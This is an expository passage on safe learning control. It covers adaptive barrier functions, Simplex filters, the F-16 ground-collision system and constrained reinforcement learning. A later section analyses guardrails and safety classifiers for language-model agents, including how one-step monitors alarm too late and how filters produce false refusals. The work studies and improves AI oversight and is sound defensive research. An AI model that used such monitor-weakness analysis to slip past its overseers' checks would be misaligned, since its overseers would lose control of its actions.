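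The researchers then tried a nonlinear controller whose settings were a time constant and a damping ratio, and scored it only by its average position error. When safety was again defined only as a threshold on the score, the algorithm moved towards time constants as short as 0.3 seconds. Such short time constants produced high gains that amplified the measurement noise, and the quadrotor crashed badly enough to end the experiment.

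The two scores probably explain the difference. The score for the linear controller also penalised tilt, rotation and control effort, so dangerous flying lowered it. Scoring only position error rewards aggressive flying until the aircraft loses control, so the score gives little warning of the danger.

For the next attempt, the researchers limited the quadrotor's rotation to 0.5 radians per second, about 29 degrees per second. The algorithm stopped before the dangerous region and found that more damping allowed a slightly shorter time constant within the limit. The limit left little margin, because the manoeuvre is difficult at less than 0.4 radians per second.

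In a later test the quadrotor flew a circle with a radius of one metre. Starting from data at 1 metre per second, the algorithm safely raised the speed to 1.8 metres per second, where the average position error reached the 0.2-metre limit. The best settings changed with speed. At 1 metre per second the quadrotor could follow the circle aggressively, but at higher speeds it lagged behind the moving target and needed lower gains.

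The experiments did not use the theorem's exact conditions. The researchers dropped the explicit limit on how fast a measurement can change and fixed the pessimistic bound at two standard deviations, which roughly limits the risk of each trial but not of the whole series. They also had to choose the Gaussian process's smoothness assumptions in advance, and the bounds may be wrong if the real function changes more abruptly than assumed. The evidence is therefore good for two-setting controllers whose engineers know roughly how the aircraft behaves. Berkenkamp and colleagues describe the method as mostly suited to problems with few settings.

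### Margins that shrink with uncertainty

SafeOpt tests complete controllers one at a time, but an adaptive controller has to stay within its limits at every moment while its estimates change. One way to do this is to define a barrier function h, which is positive inside the permitted region and zero at its edge, and to limit how fast h may fall, with the limit tightening as h approaches zero.

That condition needs an accurate model. An earlier adaptive version by Andrew Taylor and Aaron Ames allowed for unknown parameters by forbidding h to fall, so the plant could never move closer to the limit. They also proposed applying this rule only near the limit, but then the controller can switch rapidly on and off.

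Lopez, Slotine and How (2020), in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, replaced the strict rule with a margin that depends on uncertainty. A plant with one unknown shows how the method works. Suppose that

dx/dt = u − θ

where θ is an unknown drift towards the limit at x = 0. The controller has an estimate θ̂ and an adaptation rate g. Consider the quantity

B = x − (θ̂ − θ)²/(2g)

If B never becomes negative, neither does x. When the controller raises θ̂ at the rate g, the terms containing the unknown θ cancel, which leaves

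dB/dt = u − θ̂

The controller can calculate this, so it can choose u to stop B from crossing zero. It cannot calculate B itself, but if the estimate is wrong by at most E, then B is at least x − E²/(2g). The controller treats this lower bound as its distance from the limit, which leaves a margin of E²/(2g).

The margin makes the controller conservative, and the formula shows that either faster adaptation or a smaller possible error would reduce it. In the simulated aircraft that Lopez and colleagues used, one aerodynamic parameter could lie anywhere between −3 and 1, so the error could be as large as 4, and the adaptation rate was 20. This parameter therefore contributes 4²/40 = 0.4 to the margin. Adapting ten times faster would cut this to 0.04, while halving the possible error would cut it to 0.1. Lopez and colleagues call the trade-off between conservatism and adaptation rate fundamental.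 They prefer to reduce the error because very fast adaptation has well-known side effects, including the reduced tolerance to delay of the standard adaptive controller.

In the one-unknown example, the adaptation gives no information about θ, because the estimate rises at the same rate whatever the measurements are, until projection stops it at the highest value the designer allows. The controller stays safe because the rising estimate makes it allow for more and more drift.

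To make the controller actually learn, Lopez and colleagues added set membership identification, which keeps the set of all parameter values that fit the measurements to within a fixed tolerance and discards the rest. Because this set never grows, neither do E and the margin, and the safety proof still holds.

In the simulation, the aircraft pulled up into a half loop with its pitch rate limited to 50 degrees per second. With set membership identification, it used 97.9 per cent of the permitted rate, and the ranges of the two unknown parameters shrank by 63 and 90.5 per cent. Without the identification, the margin kept the aircraft well below the limit. When the aircraft followed a gentle up-and-down pitch command, the ranges shrank by only 16.5 and 77.3 per cent, because the motion was less informative. If a disturbance exceeded the tolerance chosen by the designer, the controller could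 discard the true parameter values, and the proof would no longer apply.

In *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vanishing Conservativeness Under Persistency of Excitation*, Gutierrez and Hoagg (2024) proved that the margin can disappear. Their controller estimates the parameters by least squares and calculates an upper bound on the estimation error. The bound never rises, and under persistent excitation it falls to zero, so the constraint becomes the one that an engineer with a perfect model would have used.

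One simulation used a pendulum with five unknown friction and spring coefficients, each between 0 and 2.5. The pendulum had to stay within 45 degrees of upright while following a target angle that swung to 99 per cent of that limit. Because the coefficient estimates started at zero, the initial bound on their error was 5.6, although the actual error was only 0.84. A controller that kept this initial bound stayed safe but fell short near both ends of the swing. A second controller updated the constraint but kept using the initial estimates to choose its preferred commands, and it stayed safe but followed the target badly. Only the controller that used the new estimates for both purposes tracked the swing.

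The proof assumes that the model has the right form and that there is no noise, so the measurements fit the true parameters exactly. With real measurements, the bound would not fall to zero in this way. Without persistent excitation, the bound may also stay where it is, so a plant that operates steadily near a limit may keep most of its original margin.

Sometimes the designer does not know how large a disturbance can be. *Safe Learning Control with Optimality and Stability Guarantees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error, with a barrier that works without a known limit on the disturbance. The barrier uses a term like k/h, which grows without limit as h approaches zero and so eventually outweighs any bounded disturbance. The method uses a measure called gradient similarity to quantify how far safety and performance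 conflict, and balances the two while keeping the safety guarantee. The paper demonstrates the method in two simulations.

The formulation places no limit on the size of the command, however, so the guarantee does not cover an actuator that saturates.

### What constrained learning costs in the long run

Theorists use regret to measure how much worse, in total, a learning controller performs than a good controller that knew the plant from the start. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average regret per step falls towards zero. The important questions are how fast it falls and whether safety constraints slow it down.

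Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, studied the simplest version of the problem. The state and the command are single numbers, as in keeping a room at a comfortable temperature:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t)

The controller does not know a or b. It pays q·x² + r·u² at each step and has to satisfy

D_L ≤ a·x + b·u ≤ D_U

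The middle expression is the expected next state. Schiffer and Janson constrain this expectation because Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no controller can guarantee that the actual state stays within fixed limits. If the noise is bounded, the designer can keep the actual state within its limits by moving them inwards by the largest possible noise and applying them to the expected state.

Regret also depends on the controller used for comparison. Dean and colleagues in 2019 and Li and colleagues in 2021 compared their algorithms with the best linear controller, u = −K·x, that is always safe. This can be a weak standard. With Gaussian noise the state can take any value, so the only linear controller that is always safe is the dead-beat controller, K = a/b, which makes the expected next state zero. It uses a lot of effort to correct errors that are far from the limits.

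A fairer standard is the truncated linear controller, which uses −K·x when that is safe and the nearest safe command otherwise. It can also respond differently to the two limits if one is closer than the other.

The earlier algorithms achieved regret of order T^(2/3) over T steps. A short calculation shows where such a rate comes from. Suppose the controller explores for N steps, at a cost proportional to N. Its estimates are then wrong by about 1/√N. To be safe despite this error, it has to stay back from the limit by a similar amount, which costs about 1/√N at each of the T steps. The total is

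N + T/√N

and it is smallest when N is of order T^(2/3). Over a million steps, that means roughly 10,000 steps of exploration and a regret of the same order, leaving aside constants and logarithms. Without constraints, the extra cost per step depends on the square of the error, so a regret of order √T, or about 1,000, is possible. Theorists have proved that no algorithm can do better than this in general.

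Schiffer and Janson showed that a constrained controller can also achieve √T regret if the noise is large enough to push the state to a limit regularly. This works because enforcing the constraint produces useful data. Under a linear controller, u is always the same multiple of x, so the measurements determine only the combination a − b·K, much as steady operation determined only a ratio in Anderson's bursting example. Near the limit, the controller must use a different multiple to keep the state safe, which helps separate a from b.

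Suppose a = 1, b = 1, K = 0.5 and the upper limit is 1. For x between 0 and 2, the controller uses u = −0.5x, and the expected next state is 0.5x. A wrong model with a = 1.5 and b = 2 predicts the same next state, so the data cannot distinguish the two models. At x = 4, the linear command of −2 would be unsafe, so the controller uses −3 instead. The true model predicts a next state of 1, and the wrong one predicts 0. After enough such interventions, the data can distinguish the models.

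Schiffer and Janson call this "free exploration", because the controller had to change its command for safety anyway. If such changes occur in a constant share of the steps, the error after t steps is of order 1/√t, without added experiments. The constraint makes the command depart from its usual pattern, as estimation requires, whereas caution in Feldbaum's problem made the command smaller and left the controller with too little information.

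When the noise is too small to push the system to its limits often, the 2024 theorem guarantees only T^(2/3) regret. Schiffer and Janson (2025) improved this to √T for truncated linear controllers in the second part of *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*.

| Result | Compared with | Noise | Regret, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Best safe linear controller | Bounded | T^(2/3) |
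| Schiffer and Janson, 2024 | Best controller in a general nonlinear class | Sub-Gaussian and large relative to the limits | √T |
| Schiffer and Janson, 2024 | Best controller in a general nonlinear class | Any sub-Gaussian | T^(2/3) |
| Schiffer and Janson, 2025 | Best truncated linear controller | Any sub-Gaussian | √T |

(Sub-Gaussian noise is noise whose extreme values are no more common than those of some normal distribution.)

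The 2025 algorithm first explores for about √T steps, adding small random changes to a controller that is safe from the start. Its estimates then have an error of order T^(−1/4). Next, it compares the noise with the limits. If the noise reaches them often, the algorithm works in rounds that double in length, re-estimating a and b before each round, and benefits from free exploration. At every step, it also adjusts the command if necessary so that it is safe for all values of a and b that are still plausible.

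If the noise rarely reaches the limits, the algorithm uses the best unconstrained controller and corrects it when necessary. Each step needs a correction with probability at most about T^(−1/4), and each correction worsens performance by about T^(−1/4). Over T steps, the total loss is therefore at most about T × T^(−1/4) × T^(−1/4) = √T. If the constraint matters more often, the controller learns something from it.

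This result is strong but applies only to a narrow problem. The plant must be linear and one-dimensional, with no hidden lags like those in Rohrs's counterexample. The designer must know in advance the noise distribution, a range containing a and b, and the number of steps. There must also be an initial controller that keeps the expected state slightly inside its limits despite the uncertainty. Schiffer and Janson argue that this assumption is only slightly stronger than assuming that safe learning is possible at all. The probability that the algorithm is safe approaches 1 as T grows, and the rates leave out constants that could be large in a real application.

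The controller learns fastest when disturbances keep pushing it to its limits, so the safety correction has to work many times before the controller's estimates are good. Widening the limits would make these events rarer but would also slow the learning.

Schiffer and Janson expect the T^(2/3) result to hold for plants with several states, but they left open whether the √T result does. In higher dimensions, a limit may force the controller to vary its commands in only some directions, and the data could then leave some parameters unknown. They also left open whether any algorithm can achieve either rate when compared with the best of all safe controllers, which may perform much better than the best truncated linear controller.

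## Safety filters that override a high-performing controller

Lopez, Slotine and How built the safety limit into the adapting controller. Engineers can also handle performance and safety separately. One controller is designed for performance and may be fast, adaptive or too complicated to verify. A safety filter then checks each action before it reaches the plant and replaces any that are unsafe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues write in their 2021 tutorial on such filters, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, that this separation lets a designer "sidestep the common trade-off between performance and safety".

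A safety filter's guarantee does not depend on how the high-performing controller works, so engineers can retrain or replace that controller without verifying the filter again. Even an adaptive controller that nobody has proved stable could run behind such a filter. Whether this removes the trade-off between performance and safety depends on how much the filter has to block.

### A simple backup for a complex controller

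The Simplex architecture combines a complex controller that performs well but has no guarantee, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described it in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first wanted it to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update controllers while they were running.

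*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow program is correct but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, change or delete anything, and then check that the result is in order, which takes only one pass through the list. If the check fails or a timer runs out, the slow program does the work. The answer is always right, even if a person does the sorting in place of the fast program. In the worst case, the user waits for the timer and then for the slow program.

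There is usually no quick way to test whether a flight controller's rudder command is correct, so Simplex predicts the state that the command would lead to. If the simple controller could still recover from that state, Simplex allows the command. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had by then been in use for over 25 years. To benefit from the backup, the 777 should stay within the range of conditions where the older laws can keep it stable, however well the newer controller flies outside that range.

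Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. The Boeing example shows that the system gains those features only where the backup can still rescue it, so a weak backup limits a strong controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also acknowledges that the backup may guarantee safety but reduce performance.

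If the decision module returns control to the high-performing controller as soon as the danger has passed, that controller may cause the same danger again, and the system switches back and forth. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this can wear out actuators. A latched design avoids it by staying with the backup until a separate release condition holds, but this keeps the high-performing controller inactive for longer.

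### The safe set

A safety rule usually names states that the plant must not enter. For example, a car must not hit a wall. But a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour, an example from Hobbs and colleagues, still satisfies the rule even though no driver could prevent the crash. The safe set therefore contains only the permitted states from which some course of action can avoid failure forever.

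For a car that can brake at a rate of at most 1, the safe set is easy to calculate. From a speed v, the car needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, so at a distance d from the wall it is safe if

v² ≤ 2d

At a distance of 8, the highest safe speed is 4. An engineer who is unsure of the brakes and assumes they have only half their strength has to lower that speed to 2.8. If the brakes actually have their full strength, this limit is 29 per cent lower than it needs to be.

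Reachability analysis extends this calculation to more complicated plants. For each state x, it finds the closest that the plant would come to failure if the controller did everything possible to avoid it:

V(x) = the maximum, over all policies, of the minimum, over all future times, of the distance to failure

The safe set contains every state where V is zero or more. For a car approaching the wall, V is d − v²/2. At a distance of 8 and a speed of 3, V is 3.5, so the car can stop 3.5 short of the wall. At the same distance and a speed of 5, V is −4.5, so it cannot avoid a crash.

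Engineers often compute V on a grid of states. With 100 points for each quantity, the car's distance and speed require 10,000 grid points, but a plant described by ten quantities would require 10²⁰. Engineers therefore often settle for a smaller set that they can compute. In a mass-and-spring example, Hobbs and colleagues construct a set that covers about 69 per cent of the states the rule permits. They point out that a larger one is possible, so a filter based on their set would block some harmless actions.

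Instead of computing a set in advance, the filter can simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step, starting from the state that the proposed action would produce. If the simulation reaches a known safe condition without breaking a rule, the filter allows the action. A longer simulation lets the plant go further from that condition, but makes the prediction more sensitive to noise and model errors. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a similar problem with switching rules that require little computation, whose guarantees are only as good as their precomputed certificates and become conservative when those certificates are restrictive.

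### The F-16's ground-collision system

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which had been on these jets for less than two years, then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

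In this system the pilot is the high-performing controller and the backup is a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times gravity. Its designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that this order seems odd for a collision-avoidance system but call it critical to the system's acceptance. Pilots can turn the system off, and in a study during its development, one said that pilots would probably do so after a single false recovery.

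The designers therefore had to decide how late the system could act. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that a recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the 2016 dive, the aircraft fell at an average of more than 900 feet per second, a rate at which it would lose over 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. Starting earlier would allow for larger errors in the terrain map or the predicted path, but would interrupt more pilots who were in full control.

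Pilots can adjust this trade-off by selecting a second mode, which shrinks the safety buffers for low-level flying but gives less protection. The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed, because an automatic pull-up could be dangerous in these conditions.

### The nearest safe action

A filter that can only hand control to a backup acts abruptly, like a driving aid whose one response is full braking. Control barrier functions allow smaller corrections. As in the previous section, a barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, combined such functions with performance goals in a single optimisation, with cars as the intended application. In the version that serves as a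 filter, the computer solves this problem at every step:

choose the u closest to the desired action, subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h

At the edge of the set, h may not fall, so the plant cannot leave. The constant α determines how quickly the plant may approach the edge. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) notes that engineers often use this linear form, and *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) also uses it.

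Suppose that the plant is dx/dt = u and x must not exceed 1. Then h = 1 − x, and the constraint becomes

u ≤ α·(1 − x)

If x is 0.5 and the first controller outputs u = 2, a filter with α = 1 cuts it to 0.5. With α = 10, the limit is 5, so the filter does not intervene. The table compares three filters when the first controller always outputs u = 2.

| | α = 1 | α = 5 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
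| Distance from the limit at which the filter starts to act | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Time to go from 0.5 to 0.95 | 2.3 s | 0.47 s | 0.29 s |
| Braking needed when the filter starts to act | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Position 0.2 s after x = 0.8, if the command stays fixed meanwhile | 0.84 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

All three filters are safe if the computer updates the command continuously. If it updates only every 0.2 seconds, the filter with α = 10 permits u = 2 at x = 0.8, and x reaches 1.2 by the next update. The filter then requires u = −2, which takes x back to 0.8, and the cycle repeats. Each update multiplies the distance to the limit by 1 − αT, where T is the time between updates. The product αT therefore acts like the gain k in the simple loop of the first section, which also stopped settling when k reached 2.

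With α = 5, the same slow computer brings x exactly to the limit, but if the actuator is 10 per cent stronger than in the model, x overshoots to 1.02. If the real plant can slow down at a rate of at most 8, the filter with α = 10 starts braking too late even with continuous updates, and x peaks at 1.05. A permissive filter therefore needs a faster loop and a more accurate model than a cautious one.

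A large α does help against one kind of error. If an unmodelled force steadily pushes x towards the limit at a rate of 0.1, x settles beyond the limit by 0.1/α, which is 0.1 when α is 1 but only 0.01 when α is 10. (This again assumes continuous updates and an actuator with no limits.)

One way to allow for slow updates is to keep α and shrink the safe set by a margin. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common Simplex rule that bases this margin on how fast the state can change and how long a step lasts. With a top speed of 2 and steps of 0.2 seconds, the margin is 0.4, so the backup takes over at x = 0.6 and the plant can't use the range beyond that point.

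Filters can also cause problems that the first controller did not have. For example, a robot heading for a target directly behind a round obstacle stops at the obstacle's edge and never arrives, because standing still is the safe action closest to "straight ahead". *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, along with limit cycles and motions that grow without bound. These problems can appear even if the first controller alone would always have reached its target.

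In other cases no permitted action exists. This can happen when safety limits conflict with actuator limits, and *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions that rule it out for linear plants. Two safety rules can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace. If separate filters handle the two dangers, the aircraft may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary as a result. A combined filter might find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs much more to build.

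Some filters let the engineer choose how aggressively they intervene. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) add a single parameter for this to a type of filter that would otherwise act only at the edge of the safe set. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) write in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* that adaptive barrier functions often give up long-term guarantees for real-time speed.

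Hobbs and colleagues are right that the first controller no longer has to balance performance against safety, but the filter's designer still does. An ideal filter, with a perfect model and unlimited computing power, would intervene only when failure would otherwise become unavoidable. Real filters have to intervene earlier, by a margin that depends on delay, model error and actuator strength. The same factors limited the adaptive controllers in the earlier sections. Separating the filter from the controller is still useful in practice, because engineers can concentrate their verification on a small, simple component.

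### Guardrails for language-model agents

Developers often put a guardrail around a language model, a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks whatever looks unsafe. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argue that this is not enough for agents, which are models that act in the world over many steps. Harm often results from a sequence of actions that may each look harmless, and blocking an action does not make the situation safe. For example, if a model is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed and the guardrail makes it refuse to steer, the refusal causes the crash.

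In control terms, refusing is a backup policy, which works only if it leads to a safe state. A chatbot that declines a question usually leaves the world as it was. Hobbs and colleagues similarly distinguish cars, which can often stop safely, from aeroplanes, which need a backup that keeps them flying, such as a circle they can repeat. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's money may be more like the aeroplane.

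Pandya and colleagues describe the agent's situation with a true state s, which the agent cannot see, and an internal state z, which the model builds from the text it has received and its own past actions. A function ℓ(s) measures the distance to failure. For a shopping agent it could be the budget minus the total in the cart, so it is negative when the agent has overspent. The value of an internal state is the same V as in reachability analysis, the closest approach to failure under the best possible policy. For a single action a, it can be written as

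Q(z, a) = min{ℓ(s′), V(z′)}

where s′ and z′ are the states after the action and V(z′) is averaged over what might happen. V(z) is the largest Q that any action offers. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so later successes can make up for a crash. Here the minimum keeps the worst moment, and nothing that happens afterwards can raise it.

Q alone is enough to build a safety filter. If Q is positive for the proposed action, the guardrail allows it. Otherwise, the guardrail replaces it with the action that has the highest Q. In the driving tasks, the researchers extended the definition to require that the agent also reach a goal.

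They trained Q by trial and error in simulators, using a version of the equation with a discount factor of 0.99 so that the learning would converge. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model. Training it for the driving task took 66 hours on one graphics card. The usual penalty for departing from the original model would have shifted the zero point of Q, which separates safe from unsafe, so they restricted the guardrail to words to which the original model assigned a reasonably high probability.

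#### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the first simulation, a car moved at constant speed past two round obstacles. At each step the model read a description of the scene in words and chose to steer left, right or straight ahead. The researchers first let each system drive by itself:

| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
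| Trained on single actions, scored by the reference policy | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on single actions, scored by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

ReGuard came close to the reference policy although it received only text. The general-purpose models had no training for the task, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so these results do not indicate what today's best models could do. The two systems trained on single actions are a fairer comparison. One was trained on scores from a language model and the other on scores based on the actions' real consequences. The large gap between them suggests that a language model's scores are a poor substitute for those consequences.

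ReGuard erred mostly by being too permissive. It wrongly rejected only 1 per cent of the actions from which the best policy could have recovered. But it recognised only 56 per cent of the actions after which its own recovery driving failed, because it overestimated its ability to recover. GPT-5 made the opposite error, rejecting 92 per cent of the hopeless actions but also 94 per cent of the recoverable ones.

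The researchers then used the guardrails as filters over three open models of different sizes. They compared ReGuard with a version of LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, that they had retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it raised an alarm, whereas a real car would have kept moving. Its success rate was no better than the unprotected models'. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models and did not have to be retrained for each.

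Giving LlamaGuard a good recovery policy hardly helped, because its alarms came too late. In the driving instructions, the car covers 5 metres between decisions and has a turning radius of 12 metres. If it heads straight for the edge of the road, it must start turning at least 12 metres away, but a monitor that looks one step ahead raises the alarm only within 5 metres. Between 12 and 5 metres from the edge, a crash is already certain but the monitor raises no alarm, because it checks only whether the car is about to break the rule, not whether it is still in the safe set.

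In the shopping simulation, an agent could remove at most five items from a cart before checkout and had to get the total below 50 dollars. The test used only eight starting carts. ReGuard succeeded with seven of them (87.5 per cent), and the Llama model it was built from succeeded with five (62.5 per cent). GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training.

The third simulation tested indirect control. The guardrail wrote advice to a language model simulating a driver. The researchers gave the guardrail the correct steering choice, so it only had to persuade the driver. When it gave advice only at dangerous moments, the share of runs that reached the goal rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent, and failures fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. About a tenth of runs ended in neither success nor failure, up from almost none. With a driver that did the opposite of any advice that did not sound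 urgent, the success rate rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent.

ReGuard intervened in 62 per cent of time steps with the first driver and 72 per cent with the second. A weak driver needs frequent correction, but a filter that intervenes this often does much of the driving, so it is no longer very accurate to say that it leaves performance to another controller.

These experiments strongly support the argument about refusal, because the simulated car could not stop, but they are weaker evidence that learned filters are ready for use. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and they say explicitly that they are not proposing that language models drive cars. Their method needs a simulator that reliably reports real harm, and many tasks that people give to agents have no such simulator. The method also fixes the definition of failure during training. For a budget, that definition is a single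 number, but few other harms are as easy to measure.

### Filters on generated text

Barrier functions can also act while a model generates text. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) treats a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, as a plant whose state changes continuously from layer to layer. A classifier scores the toxicity of the last token (a word or part of one), and the barrier function h is the permitted score minus the actual score. The filter adjusts the first token's internal representation, which influences the last token through the network.

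An earlier filter by other researchers kept h above zero but allowed it to come arbitrarily close. Singh and colleagues wanted a fixed clearance ε. They used a function that grows without limit as h approaches ε:

V = ln(h/(h − ε))

If the filter keeps V finite, h stays above ε. This has been proved to work in the continuous model under several conditions, including that the filter can make corrections of any size.

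The tests used a model with only two tokens, with ε = 0.1. Each filter ran from 150 starting points, or 40 for each level of disturbance.

| | Earlier barrier filter | Filter with a fixed clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the closest approach to the toxicity limit | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Average control effort | 0.43 | 24.2 |
| Crossed the limit, no disturbance | 0% | 0% |
| Crossed the limit, disturbance of 0.1 | 55% | 18% |
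| Crossed the limit, disturbance of 0.2 | 78% | 65% |

The new filter kept about four times as far from the limit but used 56 times the effort. It lost most of its advantage at the larger disturbance. Even without disturbance, 1.3 per cent of its runs came closer to the limit than the proof allows. A plausible cause is that the proof assumes continuous corrections, while the simulation made them in steps. Correcting in steps also let x jump to 1.2 in the earlier example.

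The experiment involves only two tokens, so it does not measure how so much effort would affect the quality of a text. Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed models.

Companies deploy simpler filters, classifiers that read the user's request and the model's answer and block the exchange if either looks dangerous. For ordinary users, the drawbacks are extra computing and false refusals, which are separate from any refusals the model itself learned in training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported that their classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

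Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage design in which a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more computationally intensive one. This used a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier reading every exchange in full, with a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent on real traffic. The first stage can have many false alarms because a false alarm there adds some computation but does not cause a refusal.

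Even if a filter wrongly blocks only 0.05 per cent of harmless requests, most of its refusals can be mistaken. If one request in 100,000 were truly dangerous and the filter caught them all, it would block about fifty harmless requests for each dangerous one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the filter prevents, much as the F-16's designers had to weigh crashes against false recoveries. But better classifiers can reduce both the harm that gets through and the number of mistaken refusals, so a safe filter need not always block as many harmless requests as it does now.

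### Keeping driverless cars off the freeway

The simplest filter bars a system from a whole class of situations. On 11 November 2026 California barred the driverless cars of Waymo, a robotaxi company, from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries had resulted, and paused driverless freeway rides across the United States for the second time that year. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reported these events and the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. According to that analysis, Waymo's cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

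Such a ban needs no model of the car or estimate of how close the car is to danger, but it also blocks every safe freeway ride. A narrower filter could have excluded only freeways with closures, but it would have had to recognise closures reliably, and the incidents cast doubt on whether the cars could do that.

The ban may make some passengers less safe, because they may still travel another way. If the 82 per cent reduction applied to freeways, each ride that moved from Waymo to a human driver on the same road would be about 5.6 times as likely to involve an injury crash. A passenger who cancelled the trip would avoid that risk. If the passenger took a Waymo through the city instead, the effect would depend on how much longer the route was and how its risk per mile compared with the freeway's.

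However, the 82 per cent is an average over all of Waymo's driverless miles, so it does not measure the risk on freeways alone. An average injury rate is also a poor guide to rare events. A car driving into a closed section at speed could kill several workers, and 270 million miles may include too few such incidents to show how likely that is. The pause was therefore a reasonable short-term response to a newly discovered fault. There would be less reason to keep it if Waymo corrected the fault and freeway data showed fewer injuries than with human drivers.

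Waymo's pause also differs from the refusals that Pandya and colleagues criticise. A car that refused to continue in the middle of a freeway could cause a crash, but the pause takes effect before the trip, while the car is parked. Refusing then is safe for the car, and the remaining risk depends on how the passenger travels instead.

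## Reinforcement learning under constraints and the over-optimisation of proxy rewards

A safety filter corrects a policy's actions after the policy has chosen them. Developers can also build the safety limit into training, so that the policy learns to stay within it. The usual framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process.

An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit d on the total cost. The task is to find the policy π that solves

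maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J is the expected total reward and J_C the expected total cost. Both totals usually discount the future, multiplying whatever happens at step t by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1.

Because J_C is an expectation, the limit applies only to the average over runs. Suppose a delivery robot may bump into things an average of 25 times per run. A policy that causes 250 bumps in one run out of ten and none in the others meets this limit exactly. The barrier functions in the previous sections were stricter because they restricted every moment of every run.

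### The multiplier as a controller

The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into a weighted sum, J(π) − λ·J_C(π), where the Lagrange multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the algorithm adjusts it during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I·(J_C − d))

The multiplier λ rises while the policy's cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) treat this as a feedback loop in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The plant is the policy in training, the measurement is its cost, and λ is the controller's output. Because λ accumulates past violations, the update rule is integral control with gain K_I.

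The example from the first section shows why this overshoots. Performance was 10x − x², the limit was x ≤ 3, and the right multiplier was 4. Suppose that training changes x at the rate 10 − 2x − λ, and that λ changes at the rate K_I·(x − 3) but cannot fall below zero. If both start at zero, λ stays at zero until x passes 3. Because λ rises only while x is above 3, x must exceed the limit before λ can reach the value needed to enforce it.

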